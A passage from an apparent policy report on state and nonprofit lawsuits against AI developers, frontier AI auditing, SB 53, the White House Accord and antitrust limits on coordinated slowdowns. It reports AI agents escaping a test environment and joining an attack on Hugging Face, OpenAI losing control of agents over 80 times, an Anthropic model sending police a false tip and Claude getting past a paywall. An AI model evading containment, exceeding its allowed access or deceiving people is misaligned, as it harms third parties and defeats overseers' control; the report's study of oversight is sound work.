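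- OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it knew that its safeguards were too weak.
- It ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their test environment.
- It obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Bonta also writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the most informative new fact in the complaint, but it needs some caution because it is an opponent's summary of an admission. "Lost control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an agent attacking another company, and without OpenAI's list, outsiders can't tell how many of the incidents were serious.

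California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people lost and pay $2,500 for each violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled Californians.

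OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The claim of constructive engagement contradicts the obstruction charge only in general terms. A judge could test it by comparing what the subpoenas demanded with what OpenAI handed over.

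Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents. Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police and that Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The nonprofits' lawyers include the head of LASST, another group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. But incidents at other companies don't rebut Bonta's claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. To prove it, he would have to show what the company promised and what its staff knew at the time.

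The nuisance claim is harder to predict. California courts have applied public nuisance law to companies that promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker. The plaintiffs in the private suit must also have lost money or property to sue under the competition law, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The ten counts include a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation against the company (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The suit cites the death of Adam Raine, which OpenAI denies causing.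 No court has ruled on the merits of the California, Florida or nonprofit cases.

### What a failed lawsuit can reveal

If a judge lets a case proceed, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Much of this evidence becomes public when lawyers attach it to their filings or use it at trial. Elon Musk's failed suit against OpenAI, for example, put Ilya Sutskever's memo and several directors' testimony on the public record. Bonta's investigation produced the figure of 80 incidents before any judge had considered the case.

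A settlement can stop this process, as it did when Meta's leaders settled with shareholders before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. Companies can also keep their lawyers' advice confidential and ask courts to seal trade secrets.

Lawsuits may also make developers less candid. In August OpenAI volunteered that its staff had missed warnings before the attack, and in November similar facts appeared in the complaint against it. Lawyers at another developer could reasonably advise it to publish less after its next accident. A legal duty to report serious incidents would weaken the incentive to withhold information, because developers could be penalized for staying silent, but SB 53's threshold is too high to cover accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

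### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor could check a developer's claims before anyone has been harmed or filed a suit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use non-public information to verify what a company says about safety and security. They argue that testing a finished model is not enough, since a model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside uses it. An auditor may also need to see how the company trained the model, how it allocates computing power and what its managers decided, and to interview its staff. With this access, an auditor could have counted the days of testing in Nora's case, or worked out how much computing power OpenAI gave to safety research after promising it a fifth.

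The proposal has four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the audit involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on what the company provides | A starting point for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
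| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust and a fuller view of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A determined developer could still deceive its auditor at both levels that companies can reach today. A good result should therefore make readers more confident in the company's claims, by an amount that depends on the level, but would not prove that the company is honest. It would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

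One proposal would give the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. These terms are stricter than those for METR's examination of the Hugging Face attack, which let OpenAI remove most kinds of non-public information.

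Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from greater demand for audits. That is a reason to scrutinise their case for auditing, though they also propose rules that would constrain their own organisations.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, the procedures that keep staff and systems within the rules, are due by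 31 January 2027.

The companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can start by checking a company against its own safety framework, but by the time the standards arrive, the contract may already limit what the auditor can examine. The Accord itself carries no fine for a company that breaks its promise by missing the deadline, but a regulator might treat it as deception if the company told customers that it had complied.

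### Paper compliance and dependent auditors

Legally requiring developers to follow their own frameworks encourages them to write vague ones. A developer that promises eight weeks of tests and runs seven breaks SB 53, but one that promises "appropriate testing" can run six days and argue that it complied, so lawyers will prefer the second wording. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but a regulator could still require each company to include measurable commitments of its choice in its framework.

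*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then checks their claims. So far California has done more trusting than checking, so the report recommends that the state build its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Two contributors to the report now work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

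Auditors also depend on the companies they audit if those companies choose and pay them. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a possible remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories they audited also cut their pollution.

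Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also recommend a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the US created for accountants after Enron. Having only six large clients and few qualified auditors would make random assignment harder, but not a common fund. If each company paid $20 million a year, the fund would receive $120 million annually, and no company could threaten to take its business elsewhere.

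### Security and secrecy

Disclosure can help attackers. A detailed account of how agents escaped from a test environment might show others where to look for weaknesses, and a description of the security around model weights might help someone steal them. SB 53 lets developers remove such details from published documents if they describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. It also exempts incident reports from public records requests.

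These exceptions address most of the security concerns, but they also make it easier for companies to hide embarrassing facts. For example, a company could remove the sentence "staff ignored two alerts" even though it would help an attacker very little. An outside auditor who can read both the original and redacted versions is well placed to judge whether the company removed a passage for security or to protect its reputation.

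### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Antitrust law limits the agreements companies can make with one another. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

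US antitrust law prohibits companies from agreeing to restrain trade, but not from holding the same view in public. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar conduct by competitors is not enough for such a suit unless other facts suggest an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need evidence of private contacts. Even a weak suit could discourage executives from discussing a common limit on training, which is close to what Anthropic says it needs before it can promise to pause.

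Audits and individual pauses carry much less legal risk than coordinated action, because each company can decide on them alone. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could clarify, for example, that companies may share details of a dangerous security flaw but not their release dates or prices.

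### What has changed so far?

Legal pressure changed conduct most clearly when OpenAI gave Bonta's office a count of incidents that it had not given the public. Bonta says the company did so reluctantly and without most of the details.

The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, as legislators acknowledged in its text, so the law did not cause this practice. It has made ignoring a framework riskier, but no public evidence yet shows that a company has tested a model for longer or delayed a release because of the law. Outside access has grown, notably through OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments in November 2026. OpenAI announced the pilot after the Hugging Face attack, three disputed dismissals and a state investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which of these prompted it.

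The next few weeks will provide better evidence:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies' outside auditors and internal safety teams, under the White House Accord |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect, and California's duty to publish annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports begins |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls, under the Accord |

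California's summaries will be anonymous, so readers will not learn which company had an incident or whose employees reported it. A low number of whistleblower reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that developers follow the law or that their employees are afraid to report violations. If the companies released their contracts with auditors, the public could see what each auditor may examine and whether it can publish findings that its client dislikes.
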